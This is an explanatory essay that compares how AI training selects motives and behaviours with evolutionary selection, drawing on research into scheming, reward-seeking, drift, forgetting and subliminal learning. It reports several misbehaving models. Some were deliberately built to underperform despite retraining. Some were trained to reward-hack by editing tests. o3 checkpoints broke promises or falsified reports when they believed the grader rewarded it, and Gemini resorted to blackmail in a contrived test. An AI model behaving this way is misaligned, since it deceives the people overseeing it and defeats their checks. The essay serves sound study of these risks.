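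Pretraining and written statements of the developers' wishes may make the intended motive easy to learn. Networks may also tend towards simple solutions, and a single general motive such as reward-seeking could take less space in the weights than dozens of special cases. Scheming has the disadvantage of being slower, because a schemer has to work out why good behaviour serves its real goal before it behaves well. A schemer that never needs to do anything except earn reward might turn into a reward-seeker as its unused plans fade.

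Another argument relies on counting possible goals. Almost any long-term goal could give an AI a reason to behave well until it has power, whereas only a few goals amount to fitness-seeking. If training picked a goal at random, it would therefore usually produce a schemer. One reader correctly objected that this argument is invalid without a claim about which goals networks tend to learn. There are vastly more meaningless strings of words than meaningful ones, yet language models mostly write sentences that make sense. The number of possible goals is evidence only if there is some reason to think that training gives each of them a similar chance.

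Geodesic's post shows how much could depend on the starting mixture of motives. It describes a model with three motives, one of which usually fails the task. The other two do equally well in training, but one of them misbehaves in new situations. For example, suppose a helpful motive produces 6% of the model's attempts and a deceptive one 4%, and that all of these attempts succeed while the rest fail. Under the plain gradient, by the time the model's success rate reaches 99%, the helpful motive produces more than 91% of the attempts and the deceptive one less than 8%. If the starting shares are swapped, the deceptive motive ends up with more than 91%. The success rate follows the same curve in both cases, so a developer watching it could not tell them apart.

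This is a calculation about three fixed motives, not a finding about language models. The closest experiment is the Alice and Bob one by Barzdukas and colleagues. In a further version, they labelled tasks with years from 2024 to 2027 and built a model that could resist repeated rounds of training. Training on 2025 tasks improved its performance on those but left it underperforming on tasks from 2026 and 2027. Further training on 2026 tasks fixed that year but not 2027. A developer who kept retraining such a model on recent tasks would see improvement each time, but the model would still underperform on the next year's tasks. As with Alice and Bob, the researchers built this tendency in deliberately.

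#### Path dependence

Mallen's graph treats every round of training alike, but the order of events may matter. Suppose an AI tries to cheat early in training, gets caught a few times and stops. Later, a subtler version of the trick might earn a higher reward, but the AI never discovers it. Mallen considers this kind of path dependence somewhat plausible, and says that if it is common, the behavioural selection model won't help much in predicting motives.

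Brown and Young trained 96 maze agents to find one object and then another, such as a red cross followed by a black ring. When the two objects shared a feature, the agents developed a much weaker preference for the second object's new feature than they otherwise would have. As a result, reversing the order of the two stages could substantially change what an agent ended up pursuing.

These results support Mallen's doubt, though they come from small networks in simple mazes. They also suggest that prediction is possible despite path dependence. The agents' choices between unfamiliar pairs of objects were fairly consistent. In about 90% of new pairs, a score for each object correctly predicted which one the agent would choose more often. Brown and Young could also predict these preferences from an agent's training history, using a model with only a few adjustable parameters.

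### When reward-seeking wins

Mallen's argument about new environments suggests that more varied training should favour reward-seeking. *Physics of RL*, a 2026 post, turns this into a mathematical model. It sorts each attempt at a task into those in which the AI reasons about how to get reward and those in which it does not. The average reward in an environment is then:

R = ps + (1 − p)l

Here p is the probability of reward-seeking, s is the average reward of attempts that involve it, and l is the average reward of the others. The post calls s the reward-seeking skill and l the local skill, because l comes from habits that suit one environment. The skill gap is s − l. Under the plain gradient, the log-odds of reward-seeking change at a rate proportional to p(1 − p)(s − l), so reward-seeking grows only while s is greater than l.

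Both skills also improve with practice, and each improves faster the more attempts use it. The post calls this ease of improvement learnability. Either skill can eventually reach a perfect score, so the outcome depends on where each starts and how quickly it improves. Reward-seeking can win if it starts with an advantage and the local skill improves slowly. It can also win without an initial advantage if it is much easier to learn.

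Suppose reward-seeking occurs in 1% of attempts and earns 0.6, while the other attempts use a local skill and earn 0.3. To keep the example simple, assume that the reward-seeking skill stays at 0.6 and that the frequency of reward-seeking and the local skill are equally easy to change. Almost all the practice goes to the local skill, which reaches 0.6 by the time reward-seeking has risen from 1% to about 1.01% of attempts. Reward-seeking then no longer has an advantage.

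The result changes when the AI trains in many environments at once, because learning can transfer between them. Suppose a greater tendency to think about reward transfers fully from each environment to all the others, while local skills do not transfer at all. Each added environment then increases reward-seeking everywhere but improves local skills only in that environment. With about 125 environments like the one above, reward-seeking passes 50% before the local skills catch up. If reward-seeking starts at 0.1% instead of 1%, this takes about 1,220 environments.

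The post defines critical diversity as the smallest number of environments at which reward-seeking wins. In its simulations, which use up to 10,000 environments, critical diversity rises as the starting probability of reward-seeking falls, and the relationship is roughly a straight line on logarithmic scales. A low starting probability might delay reward-seeking without preventing it. The pattern still appears when the environments differ, as long as reward-seeking helps on average and transfers at least as well as the local skills.

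Nobody has yet shown that these conditions hold in real training. The model also assumes that every attempt falls into one of two groups, that the effects of different environments add up, and that getting better at one kind of attempt doesn't help with the other. The last assumption is especially doubtful, because an AI that reasons about its grader still has to write working code. The post also considers a version in which local skill helps reward-seeking attempts, and predicts that reward-seeking would win more easily there.

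One reader objected that if reward-seeking depends on local skill to get anything done, the extra reasoning may be wasted, and improving the local skill would be a better use of training. Another pointed out that arithmetic, like reward-seeking, transfers well between environments, so varied training could favour general competence instead.

The post proposes testing the model by giving language models a known skill gap, training them in single environments and then in several, and measuring how much each skill transfers. Until someone does this, the claim that more varied training produces more reward-seeking remains a reasonable hypothesis, and the critical numbers are only illustrations.

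### Giving two copies opposite beliefs

Some models already reason openly about their graders, the processes that score their outputs. When a user asked one late checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 for an odd number, the model noticed stray text about a grader that rewarded even numbers and gave an even one. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues report this example in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), but argue that written reasoning is not a reliable measure of reward-seeking. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints mentioned graders in 30% to 32% of their transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%.

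Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI measured how far a model's behaviour changes with its beliefs about the grader. They could not just state the grader's preferences in the prompt, because a capable model may recognise a test and act accordingly. When they tried this with GPT-5.5, it followed the user's preference because it took the conflict between user and grader to be a test. They therefore used synthetic document finetuning. The documents described what a grader rewards but never showed an AI responding to it, so that the model would have no behaviour to copy.

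Changing one belief is not enough. Suppose a model learns that the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in the programming language Python, and starts to use them. It may be trying to please the grader, or it may have concluded that users like them too. The researchers therefore trained two copies of each model. One copy learned that the grader prefers comprehensions and that users prefer ordinary loops, and the other learned the reverse. The measure of reward-seeking is the gap between the two copies:

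gap = (rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them) − (rate when users prefer them)

If the rates are 80% and 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that always follows users would have a negative gap, and one that ignores both would have a gap near zero. The researchers repeated the test with two other harmless coding style choices. They also set the grader against OpenAI's leadership and against an invented European law, which served as a control.

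#### Checks on models with known tendencies

To test whether the gap measures what it should, the researchers trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified all three. On the other three sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers blame weak training of that version, since the original model already favoured the grader. That explanation is plausible, but the method still appears to have given the wrong answer for one of the three models.

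A separate check used models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to reward-hack by editing the tests for their code. For comprehensions on short tasks, the average gap rose from 33 points in the unmodified gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the reward-hacking version. In Kimi K2.5 it rose only from 2 to 15, which fits Redwood's impression that Kimi had learned reward-seeking less thoroughly. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models had apparently learned something broader than how to edit tests.

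#### How the gap changed during o3's training

The main experiment used four checkpoints from a capabilities-only reinforcement learning run for o3, with no safety training. For each checkpoint, the researchers trained 36 copies with different pairs of beliefs and gave them 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, the gap in favour of the grader grew from the early to the late checkpoints, whichever authority the grader was in conflict with. The gap changed little when the conflict was between other authorities, such as users and leadership.

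This contrast is the best evidence that training increased reward-seeking. If the later checkpoints had simply been better at absorbing documents, the other gaps should probably have grown too. However, the growth was clear on only two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two, and the researchers do not know why.

They then replaced coding style with honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, but could finish its task only by using it. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The table shows how often each broke the promise:

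| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

At the early checkpoint, the odds of breaking the promise were about twice as high under one belief as under the other. By the late checkpoint, they were nearly 70 times as high. The late checkpoint already broke the promise at close to the higher rate before it read any documents. Learning that the grader rewards honesty made it mostly honest, but learning that leadership demands honesty made little difference. The pattern was similar in a test that tempted the model to falsify reports to a regulator.

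A developer who saw only the 9% rate of broken promises would probably conclude that the model keeps its promises, but the same checkpoint broke them most of the time when it had a different belief about what earns reward.

#### Limits of the method

The result comes from one training run and from checkpoints that had not had the safety training models usually get before release. It therefore does not show how the released o3 behaves, or that reinforcement learning always has this effect. Most of the tasks were also short and simple, unlike the long projects that companies increasingly use AI agents for.

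A small gap would not show that a model is free of reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents and training many times before the method worked, and models did not always recall the new beliefs when they mattered. A more capable model might also detect that its beliefs had been altered and hide its usual behaviour. The size of a single gap is also hard to interpret, because one authority's documents may have been more convincing than another's. Comparing checkpoints is safer because they were all trained on the same documents. But the method assumes these documents changed only the intended beliefs, and the researchers did not check this broadly on unrelated prompts.

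The gap also reflects only the authorities the researchers chose to compare. A model might give more weight to something they left out, such as OpenAI's published rules for its models' behaviour.

Even a large and reliable gap would only partly answer Mallen's question, because it would show that a model follows the grader but not why. A model that values reward for its own sake would have a large gap, and so would a schemer that pleases the grader to protect some other goal. Mallen's test, which offers a high reward for doing harm, might help to distinguish the two, but only if the model believes the offer. Penalising the behaviour would not settle the question either, since a reward-seeker could learn that this particular grader punishes broken promises.

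## Why behaviours persist, drift or disappear

Training can't select between two motives that earn the same reward, and it can't reliably select between two behaviours that earn almost the same reward. Every round of feedback involves some luck, so if the difference in reward is small enough, luck determines which behaviour spreads. Feedback also has little effect on behaviours that rarely occur. An unwanted behaviour may therefore last, or a useful one disappear, even though the measure favours neither result.

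### How noise limits selection

Suppose half of a herd carries a gene variant that has no effect. Some cows leave more calves than others by chance, so the variant's share changes a little in each generation. This is called drift, and it is stronger in small populations. *Fruit of Preterition* gives the variance of the random change in a variant's share p as about p(1 − p)/Nₑ. A share of 50% typically moves by about five percentage points in a generation if Nₑ is 100, and by about half a point if Nₑ is 10,000.

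The effective population size, Nₑ, is the size of an idealised population that would drift as much as the real one. It is usually much smaller than the number of animals. For example, a herd of 1,000 cows and 10 bulls has an effective size of about 40, because every calf gets half its genes from one of the 10 bulls.

Selection adds a steady push to this random movement. If a variant raises fitness by a proportion s, the logarithm of its odds rises by about s in each generation. Drift alone would eliminate one variant or the other in roughly Nₑ generations, and over that time selection moves the log-odds by about s·Nₑ. Selection therefore has a reliable effect only if, roughly:

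|s|·Nₑ ≥ 1

*The Case for Junk DNA* gives the same threshold for harmful variants as for useful ones, since only the size of s matters. The table uses a standard formula to calculate the probability that the descendants of a single mutant bacterium eventually take over the whole population.

| Effective population size | Mutation has no effect | 0.1% advantage | 0.1% disadvantage |
|---|---|---|---|
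| 100 | 1% | 1.1% | 0.9% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.2% | About 4 in a trillion |

In the small population, |s|·Nₑ is 0.1, and the harmful mutation is almost as likely to take over as the useful one. In the large population, |s|·Nₑ is 10, and the useful mutation is 20 times as likely to take over as a mutation with no effect, while the harmful one practically never does. Even so, the useful mutation disappears 99.8% of the time, usually in the first few generations, when only a few bacteria carry it.

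In 1968 the geneticist Motoo Kimura proposed that drift causes most evolutionary change at the molecular level. Proteins varied a great deal within species, and differences between species had built up steadily. *Molecular Population Genetics* explains that selection could have caused all this only through an implausible number of deaths or failures to reproduce. Kimura's neutral theory holds that most of the variants are equally good and that chance determines which of them spread.

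Tomoko Ohta extended the theory in the 1970s to nearly neutral mutations, most of them slightly harmful. These should build up in small populations, where selection is too weak to remove them. *A Comparative Analysis of Long‐Term Effective Population Sizes Across Eukaryotes* tested this on a wide range of organisms and at first found no significant relationship with population size. The predicted relationship appeared only when the analysis accounted for whether a species reproduces sexually. Ohta's prediction has some support, but population size alone is a poor guide to how well selection works.

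### Noise in training

Training has a comparable source of noise, because each update uses only a batch of examples. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, point out that the variance of the estimated gradient is proportional to 1/B, where B is the batch size. The variance of drift is proportional to 1/Nₑ in the same way. To compare noise with signal, they define the gradient noise scale, which in its simplest form is:

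B_noise = tr(Σ)/|G|²

Here tr(Σ) is the total variance of the gradient across individual examples, and |G|² is the squared length of the true gradient. In a batch of this size, noise and signal are about equal. With the best step size, an update makes half as much progress as it would with the true gradient. With a batch a tenth as large, it makes about 9% as much.

*OpenGNS* (Aach, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the noise scale in more than 400 training runs. For language models it reached about a million tokens, and models of different sizes had similar values when they predicted text equally well. The noise scale also tends to rise during training. As a model improves, the remaining signal weakens relative to the noise, so later improvements need larger batches.

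Batch size therefore resembles Nₑ, but it doesn't strictly limit what a model can learn. Over 10,000 updates, a consistent push grows 10,000-fold, while random pushes partly cancel and grow only about 100-fold, so a preference far too weak to detect in one batch can still eventually shape the model. A smaller learning rate also helps, because it spreads the learning over more batches. Evolution also averages over many generations, but drift may eliminate a variant before selection can act. In pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, the training data keep supplying examples of a behaviour, however rarely the model would produce it.

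Batch noise in gradient descent is also not mathematically identical to the noise in evolution. Grimmer (2026) proves in *Direct From Darwin* that gradient descent can simulate an evolving asexual population, but only with added noise whose structure depends on the mutation rate and on changes in the population's variance. Ordinary batch noise need not have that structure. In *Learning to generalize in evolution through annealed population heterogeneity*, Ferretti, Kardar and Murugan (2025) model a population in which each organism encounters a random environment, much as each training update uses a random batch. Under strong selection and rare mutation, the effective population size becomes approximately N/(1 + V/f²), where N is the actual population size, f is average fitness and V is the variance in fitness between environments. If the standard deviation is half the average, the effective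 population size falls by about 20%.

#### Drift between equally good answers

Reinforcement learning is a closer match, because the model supplies its own examples. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that sampling a limited number of answers to each question adds noise with the same p(1 − p) pattern as genetic drift. The variance is inversely proportional to the number of answers, so this number corresponds to Nₑ, although the learning rate also matters.

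Suppose a model has three correct ways to solve a problem and uses each a third of the time. If it samples 16 answers, the three can't appear equally often, so one gets slightly more reinforcement than the others. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a small experiment of this kind with GRPO, in which one correct option came to dominate even when all three started out equal. The other two became so rare that they were hardly ever sampled, and they could not recover. The success rate stayed high, so it didn't reveal the change.

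Researchers give different explanations for why one option displaces others that are equally good. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) treats it as pure drift, in which neither of two options has an advantage and chance eventually eliminates one. Rad and colleagues find that the more common option also grows faster, and Barzdukas and colleagues found the same for whole policies. On either account, early luck can make an option the model's standard behaviour even if it is no better than the others. A harmless verbal habit could spread this way, and a second run with different random samples might produce a different habit.

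Some reported losses of variety may simply be due to problems with numerical precision. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a variant of GRPO had been losing variety in one training setup, but began to gain it once the precision was fixed.

### How unused traits decay

Drift can also damage traits that no longer matter. The Mexican tetra is a fish that lives in both surface waters and caves, and many cave populations are blind. Darwin attributed the loss of eyes in cave animals to disuse. In modern terms, mutations that harm the eye occur everywhere, but selection doesn't remove them in the dark.

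In *The importance of selection in the evolution of blindness in cavefish*, Cartwright, Schwartz and colleagues (2017) doubt that mutation alone is enough to explain the blindness. Their model includes sighted fish that enter the caves and bring in working genes. If mutation produces blindness once in a million gene copies per generation, it would take about 680,000 generations to raise the blind variant from 1% to 50% in a sealed cave. If more than about one adult in a million came from outside in each generation, mutation alone would never raise the variant to 50%. They estimate that blindness needed a fitness advantage of at least 0.5%, and perhaps as much as 50%, to evolve in the Mexican tetra.

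This advantage could come from saving the energy that eyes use. Blindness could also be a side effect of selection for feeding, because increased activity of the Hedgehog genes, which guide development, improves the structures a fish uses to find food but makes its eyes degenerate.

The evidence that cavefish lost their eyes by chance is that their eye genes contain many mutations, and that blind and sighted fish survive equally well in the dark. Neither point is decisive, because the mutations could have accumulated after selection had removed the eye, and a survival test would need an enormous number of fish to detect an advantage of 0.5%. *Selection-driven trait loss in independently evolved cavefish populations* reports signs of selection in genes linked to the lost traits, and argues that chance alone is unlikely to have produced blindness so many times. Rétaux and Casane (2013), in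 *Evolution of eye development in the darkness of caves*, conclude that drift and selection both contributed. This is probably right, although selection seems to have done more to make whole populations blind.

Lenski's bacteria provide a test without migration. Within 2,000 generations, all twelve populations lost the ability to feed on ribose, a sugar absent from their broth. Lenski's group found that losing this ability raised fitness by 1% to 2%, and that the mutation responsible was unusually common. Selection and frequent mutation therefore both contributed to the loss. Researchers disagree about what caused the bacteria to lose the ability to use other foods. In 2000, Vaughn Cooper and Lenski argued that most of these losses were side effects of adapting to glucose, because they happened early, when adaptation was fastest. In 2014, Nicholas Leiby and Christopher Marx measured growth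 on different foods and attributed the losses mainly to accumulated mutations, because most occurred in populations with high mutation rates.

### Forgetting in neural networks

Neural networks also lose abilities when they train on something else, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. This happens mainly because new learning changes weights that an old ability also depends on, so it resembles the Hedgehog explanation more than Darwin's. Disuse matters less. Genes mutate whether or not an animal needs them, but a weight that receives no gradient stays almost the same, though many developers use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step.

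How much a model forgets depends on how far training moves it from the original model. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a small Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or the use of software tools, then tested it on unrelated tasks. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning achieved similar results on the new task, but supervised fine-tuning damaged the old abilities while reinforcement learning left them almost unchanged.

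The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the original and trained models, measured only on the new task. It accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition experiment and 71% in the language models. Reinforcement learning usually moves a model less because it makes some of the model's own answers more likely, whereas supervised fine-tuning may teach answers that the model would almost never have given. In the image experiment, the researchers also used supervised training with correct labels chosen to keep the network as close as possible to its starting point. This network forgot even less than the one trained with reinforcement learning.

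Shenfeld and colleagues measured useful abilities, but the same reasoning should apply to faults. Reinforcement learning on a narrow task may leave most of a model's earlier faults in place, except those that affect the reward.

### Reasoning that becomes hard to read

A reward that depends only on the final answer doesn't directly keep the reasoning readable. DeepSeek's R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, and some later models have written stranger things. METR's evaluation of GPT-5 found reasoning that included the phrases "But forging above" and "Ear illusions."

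Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, define language drift as the KL divergence between human language and a model's output. They prove that a reward for correct answers sets no upper limit on this drift, so the model's reasoning can move any distance from ordinary language without losing reward, as long as the answers stay correct. Supervised fine-tuning does limit drift, because the model has to match text that is a fixed distance from ordinary language.

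These proofs concern what is possible, so Sullivan and Koller also trained three small models on school mathematics. Other models then tried to guess the answer from part of the reasoning, without seeing the question. For Llama and Gemma, reasoning was harder to follow after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning. For Qwen there was almost no difference. Sullivan and Koller suggest this is because Qwen already gave the right answer 61% of the time and mostly had to learn to stop writing afterwards, while the other two had to learn something new. This is plausible, but it relies on comparing three models on one set of problems. The supervised models had also trained on readable worked solutions, which gave them an advantage.

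Separate runs of Llama and Gemma drifted in different directions, and models from one run had trouble following reasoning from another. Neutral drift would produce this pattern, but some changes in language may help a model. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that models mix languages more on harder problems, though they usually answer in the language of the question. In *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025), models trained with automatic checks mixed languages more than base models, and models trained by imitation or human feedback mixed them least. Selection may favour some mixing, or automatic checks may fail to discourage it.

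#### Whether readable reasoning costs performance

Sullivan and Koller also prove that any limit on language drift limits the highest possible reward. They conclude that developers of the most capable models will have to accept less readable reasoning. The proof doesn't establish this, because its measure of language drift includes changes in the answers as well as in the reasoning. A model with the highest possible reward puts all its probability on one answer to each question, and this alone makes the measured drift infinite, even if the reasoning stays clear. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift can come entirely from the answers, but they reply that if a model answers a problem correctly after reasoning like people who get it wrong, its words must have changed their meaning. That may be true of some problems, but it doesn't show how much performance a developer would lose by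 keeping the reasoning readable.

In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model on 40 kinds of puzzle, rewarding correct answers. They cut its reasoning short at different points to see whether its answer changed. After training, the reasoning mattered less to the answer on 19 tasks. On 17 tasks, it also became harder for another model to work out the answer from the reasoning. On tasks where both measures ended up low, a model trained to answer without reasoning did about as well or better.

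This looks like the decay of an unused trait. On tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 percentage points, the reasoning became more important to the answer and easier to check. Rewarding these two qualities improved both without reducing accuracy, and a little supervised training beforehand also helped. The models were small and the puzzles fairly simple, so the effect on accuracy in the most capable models remains unknown.

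The oddest examples may not be typical. One commenter on the forum post *the unintelligibility is ours notes on chain of thought* argues against generalising from o3's strange reasoning to all future reinforcement learning. Another suggests that developers could filter reasoning for readability before training on it.

### Rarely expressed behaviours

Selection has difficulty removing even a fatal gene if the gene seldom has any effect. A recessive lethal gene kills only animals that inherit two copies. If its frequency is q, each copy has a probability of about q of being paired with another, so selection removes only that proportion of copies in each generation. After t generations, the frequency is:

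q_t = q₀/(1 + t·q₀)

Selection removes a gene more slowly as it becomes rarer if the gene kills only animals with two copies. At a frequency of 1%, one animal in 10,000 has two copies and dies, while almost 2% carry a single copy without harm. Halving the frequency takes 100 generations, and halving it again takes another 200. If the gene starts at 0.1%, the first halving takes 1,000 generations.

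Under the plain policy gradient, a rare penalised behaviour fades in almost the same way, but for a different reason. Training barely changes the odds of something the model seldom does, so when the behaviour's probability p is small, the gradient reduces p at a rate proportional to p², which gives a formula of the same form.

Errors in scoring can also slow the decline. Rad and colleagues calculate that under GRPO, the remaining bad behaviour eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is training time, if the check sometimes rejects good answers, and to 1/t² if it never does. Ten times as much training removes 90% of what remains in the first case and 99% in the second.

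Some behaviours are rare only because their triggers are rare. R1-Zero's training run used about 333,000 questions. If one question in 10,000 triggered a behaviour, the reward could act on it on only about 33 of them. The model might show the behaviour every time the trigger appeared and still have an excellent average score. If the trigger never appeared, the reward could not act on the behaviour directly. Similarly, in the couplings that Hahm and colleagues created, the hidden behaviours almost never appeared until training on a linked behaviour brought them out.

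The comparison with recessive genes has limits, and the formula can't predict how long a triggered behaviour will last. Selection against a lethal recessive gene weakens as the gene becomes rarer, because the gene has an effect less often, but how often a trigger appears depends on the prompts. Developers who know the trigger can include it in thousands of prompts and penalise the behaviour each time, whereas a breeder can't make a recessive gene have an effect in animals with one copy. A network's behaviours also share weights, so training on other prompts may weaken or strengthen a behaviour that never appears.

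### Entrenchment and early penalties

A trait can also persist because later traits depend on it. *Fruit of Preterition* gives the example of the Krebs cycle, a set of chemical reactions by which cells obtain energy. Changing the cycle would disrupt the many other cell processes connected to it. The essay speculates that selection makes such an arrangement more permanent by continuing to improve the connected processes.

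Suppose a trait reduces fitness by 1%, and a later trait adds 5% but works only if the first is present. A mutation that removes the first trait now reduces fitness by about 4%, so selection preserves a trait it would once have eliminated. Lenski's citrate-eating bacteria show how such dependence can begin, since their new ability relied on earlier mutations.

A model that learned to solve hard problems in a mixture of languages might similarly do worse if its developers later penalised the mixing. DeepSeek's R1 may be an example, since it lost a little performance when the company rewarded consistent language. Entrenchment should generally be weaker in networks than in evolution, because one update can change an old habit together with everything that depends on it. There is little direct evidence on this from language models. Brown and Young's maze agents show that the order of training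 can have lasting effects, but not that later skills depended on earlier ones.

Early penalties can have lasting effects too, because a system that stops trying something gets no further evidence about it. Suppose a new method works half the time, and a model tries it three times early in training. All three attempts will fail one time in eight. The penalties then make the model use the method less, and it may not try it often enough for the reward to correct the mistake. Researchers who study organisations call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid and afterwards avoided cold ones too. When a poor method succeeds early by luck, the mistake is easier to correct, because the model repeats the method and the later failures count against it.

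Penalties can help developers stop an unwanted behaviour early, as in Mallen's example of an AI that stops cheating before it discovers a subtler trick. But once the behaviour stops appearing, it is no longer penalised, and some tendency towards it may remain in the weights. A different prompt or unrelated training could make it common again. Developers can also penalise only what they detect, so penalties may remove the visible signs of a behaviour without removing the behaviour itself.

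## How behaviours pass from one model to the next

A behaviour can outlast the model that first learned it, because models now write much of the text that developers use to train later models. Answers about goblins, for example, turned up in the data that OpenAI used to fine-tune GPT-5.5. Developers then choose which candidate models to release, and users choose which models to keep using. Both choices are forms of selection outside the reward in any single training run.

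### Subliminal learning

Developers often train one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. This method, called distillation, is a cheap way to produce a capable model. Surprisingly, the student sometimes learns more than the outputs show.

Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) summarises an experiment that Alex Cloud and colleagues first released in 2025. They prompted GPT-4.1, the teacher, to have a favourite animal or tree, such as the owl, and had it write data consisting only of numbers. They then trained a student model on the numbers. When asked about its preferences, the student mentioned the teacher's favourite more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a student whose teacher had no favourite. The effect, which Cloud and colleagues called subliminal learning, also appeared when the teacher wrote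 code instead of numbers.

Harmful traits passed on in the same way. A student trained on numbers generated by a misaligned teacher gave harmful answers, even though Cloud and colleagues had removed numbers with negative associations. Betley and colleagues had left numbers such as 666 in a similar dataset, so that data may still have carried harmful associations. Cloud and colleagues saw the transfer mainly when teacher and student were the same model.

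#### How numbers can carry a preference

An instruction to love owls shifts a model's activations in a roughly constant direction. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) calls this direction a steering vector, because adding it to the activations has much the same effect as giving the instruction. The shift also slightly changes which numbers the model writes, in a way that depends on the model's weights. A student with the same starting weights can match those numbers by learning the same shift, which also gives it the love of owls. Breeders would call this preference a correlated response to selection for the number pattern.

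The researchers tested this by removing the vector from the teacher's activations while it wrote the numbers, with the instruction still in place. The students picked up almost none of the trait. The account also explains why some traits don't transfer. For four of 16 animals, including raccoons and frogs, adding the vector never made a Qwen model favour the animal, and students never learned to favour it either. A different model represents owls differently, so the numbers should pass little of the trait to it. Consistent with this, OLMo's own steering vectors made it worse at predicting the numbers that Qwen wrote under the same instructions.

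*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes earlier work that found most of the signal in the rare tokens where teachers with different traits would have written different things. Leaving those tokens out of training removed most of the transfer. Cleaning the data this way may not be enough, because *The Balloon Effect* (2026) reports that students still differed according to their teacher after the researchers fixed the values that carried the trait. In one case the effect reversed, and students of a teacher that preferred ravens became more inclined to choose snails. Students can also pick up related traits. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), a teacher's favourite colour made students favour similar colours too.

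Training data can change a model's preferences even when no teacher model generated the data. Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, trained models on uniformly random numbers, but skipped those that they calculated would push the model away from a chosen animal. This changed the animal that a model named as its favourite. The numbers that worked best differed between models, and even between runs with different random seeds. These results are preliminary, but they suggest that choosing which data to keep can create a preference that nobody put in the data.

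#### Where it fails

Subliminal learning is fragile in open models. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) traces it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes a model's weights and trains a small addition to them. How well a preference passed depended strongly on the size of this addition, called its rank. A preference for cats passed best at rank 8 and one for eagles at rank 64, and transmission of both weakened at much higher ranks. When the researchers trained all the weights, the effect disappeared. Blank and colleagues also found the effect only with low-rank training.

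How often a student shows the behaviour also depends on its prompt. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen student under its usual system prompt, the standing instruction that begins "You are Qwen". At rank 32, the student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers about favourite animals under the same prompt, but in only 13% without it. The untrained model mentioned them in 9%.

These findings make subliminal learning less worrying for a developer who trains all of a model's weights, but they do not establish what happened in GPT-4.1, because Cloud and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service and OpenAI does not disclose how the service works. It is also unclear how much of a preference the students acquire. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* points out that a student of an owl-loving teacher may have learned to favour owls or merely to bring them up.

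#### Transfer through scores

A hidden preference can also pass between models through reinforcement learning, where the student never sees the other model's writing. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had small models write lists of numbers or invented words. A judge model with a favourite animal scored each list by the probability it assigned to that list. For comparison, they ran the same training with a judge that preferred a different animal.

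In 17 of 48 settings, the student's preference reliably moved towards the judge's animal. The effects were very small. For example, a shift of 0.035 on the scale used changes the relative probability of two animals' names by about 7%. In several settings, the animals that students named did not measurably change. Judges that liked rude, harsh or persuasive answers did affect what students wrote in some cases.

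Kim and Choi express the first training step as a covariance, much like the first term of the Price equation. A judge's preference for an animal can pass to the student only if the judge tends to give higher scores to lists that move the student towards that animal when reinforced. Judges from another model family gave high scores to different lists, and the researchers detected no transfer from them.

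### Inherited traits that survive filtering

Models can inherit traits without subliminal learning. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, a post from June 2026, examines traits of the company's Gemini 3 Flash, which sometimes doubts that the year is 2026 and sometimes resorts to blackmail in a highly contrived test.

The researchers took 10,000 prompts from the training data for the open model Olmo and had several models answer them. They then trained the base version of Flash on each set of answers. Both traits persisted when the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the answers, but not when the answers came from the Chinese models Kimi or GLM, or from Olmo's original data. The prompts were the same each time, so the difference must come from the answers. A third trait, distress when a user repeatedly tells the model it is wrong, depended little on which model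 had written the answers.

Deleting the examples that show a trait may not stop the student from learning it. For 734 of the prompts, an answer mentioned a date. Deleting these prompts from the Gemini-written data had almost no effect on the confusion about dates, but keeping them and replacing Gemini's answers with Olmo's removed it. The same was true of blackmail when these changes were made to 540 prompts that led to role-play. Google DeepMind suggests that when the clearest examples are gone, similar behaviour elsewhere in the data has the same effect. The student may generalise from milder examples, or it may infer a whole persona from the remaining answers.

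Google DeepMind counts these results as evidence against subliminal learning, because Flash and Pro did not start from the same weights. The students were also less confused about dates than their teachers but more prone to blackmail, so they did not simply copy their teachers' rates. Traits can therefore pass between related models even when the narrow conditions for subliminal learning do not hold.

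### Selection by developers

Mallen's basic behavioural selection model leaves out the tests that developers run before releasing an AI, but an extension of it covers how these tests affect the AI's motives.

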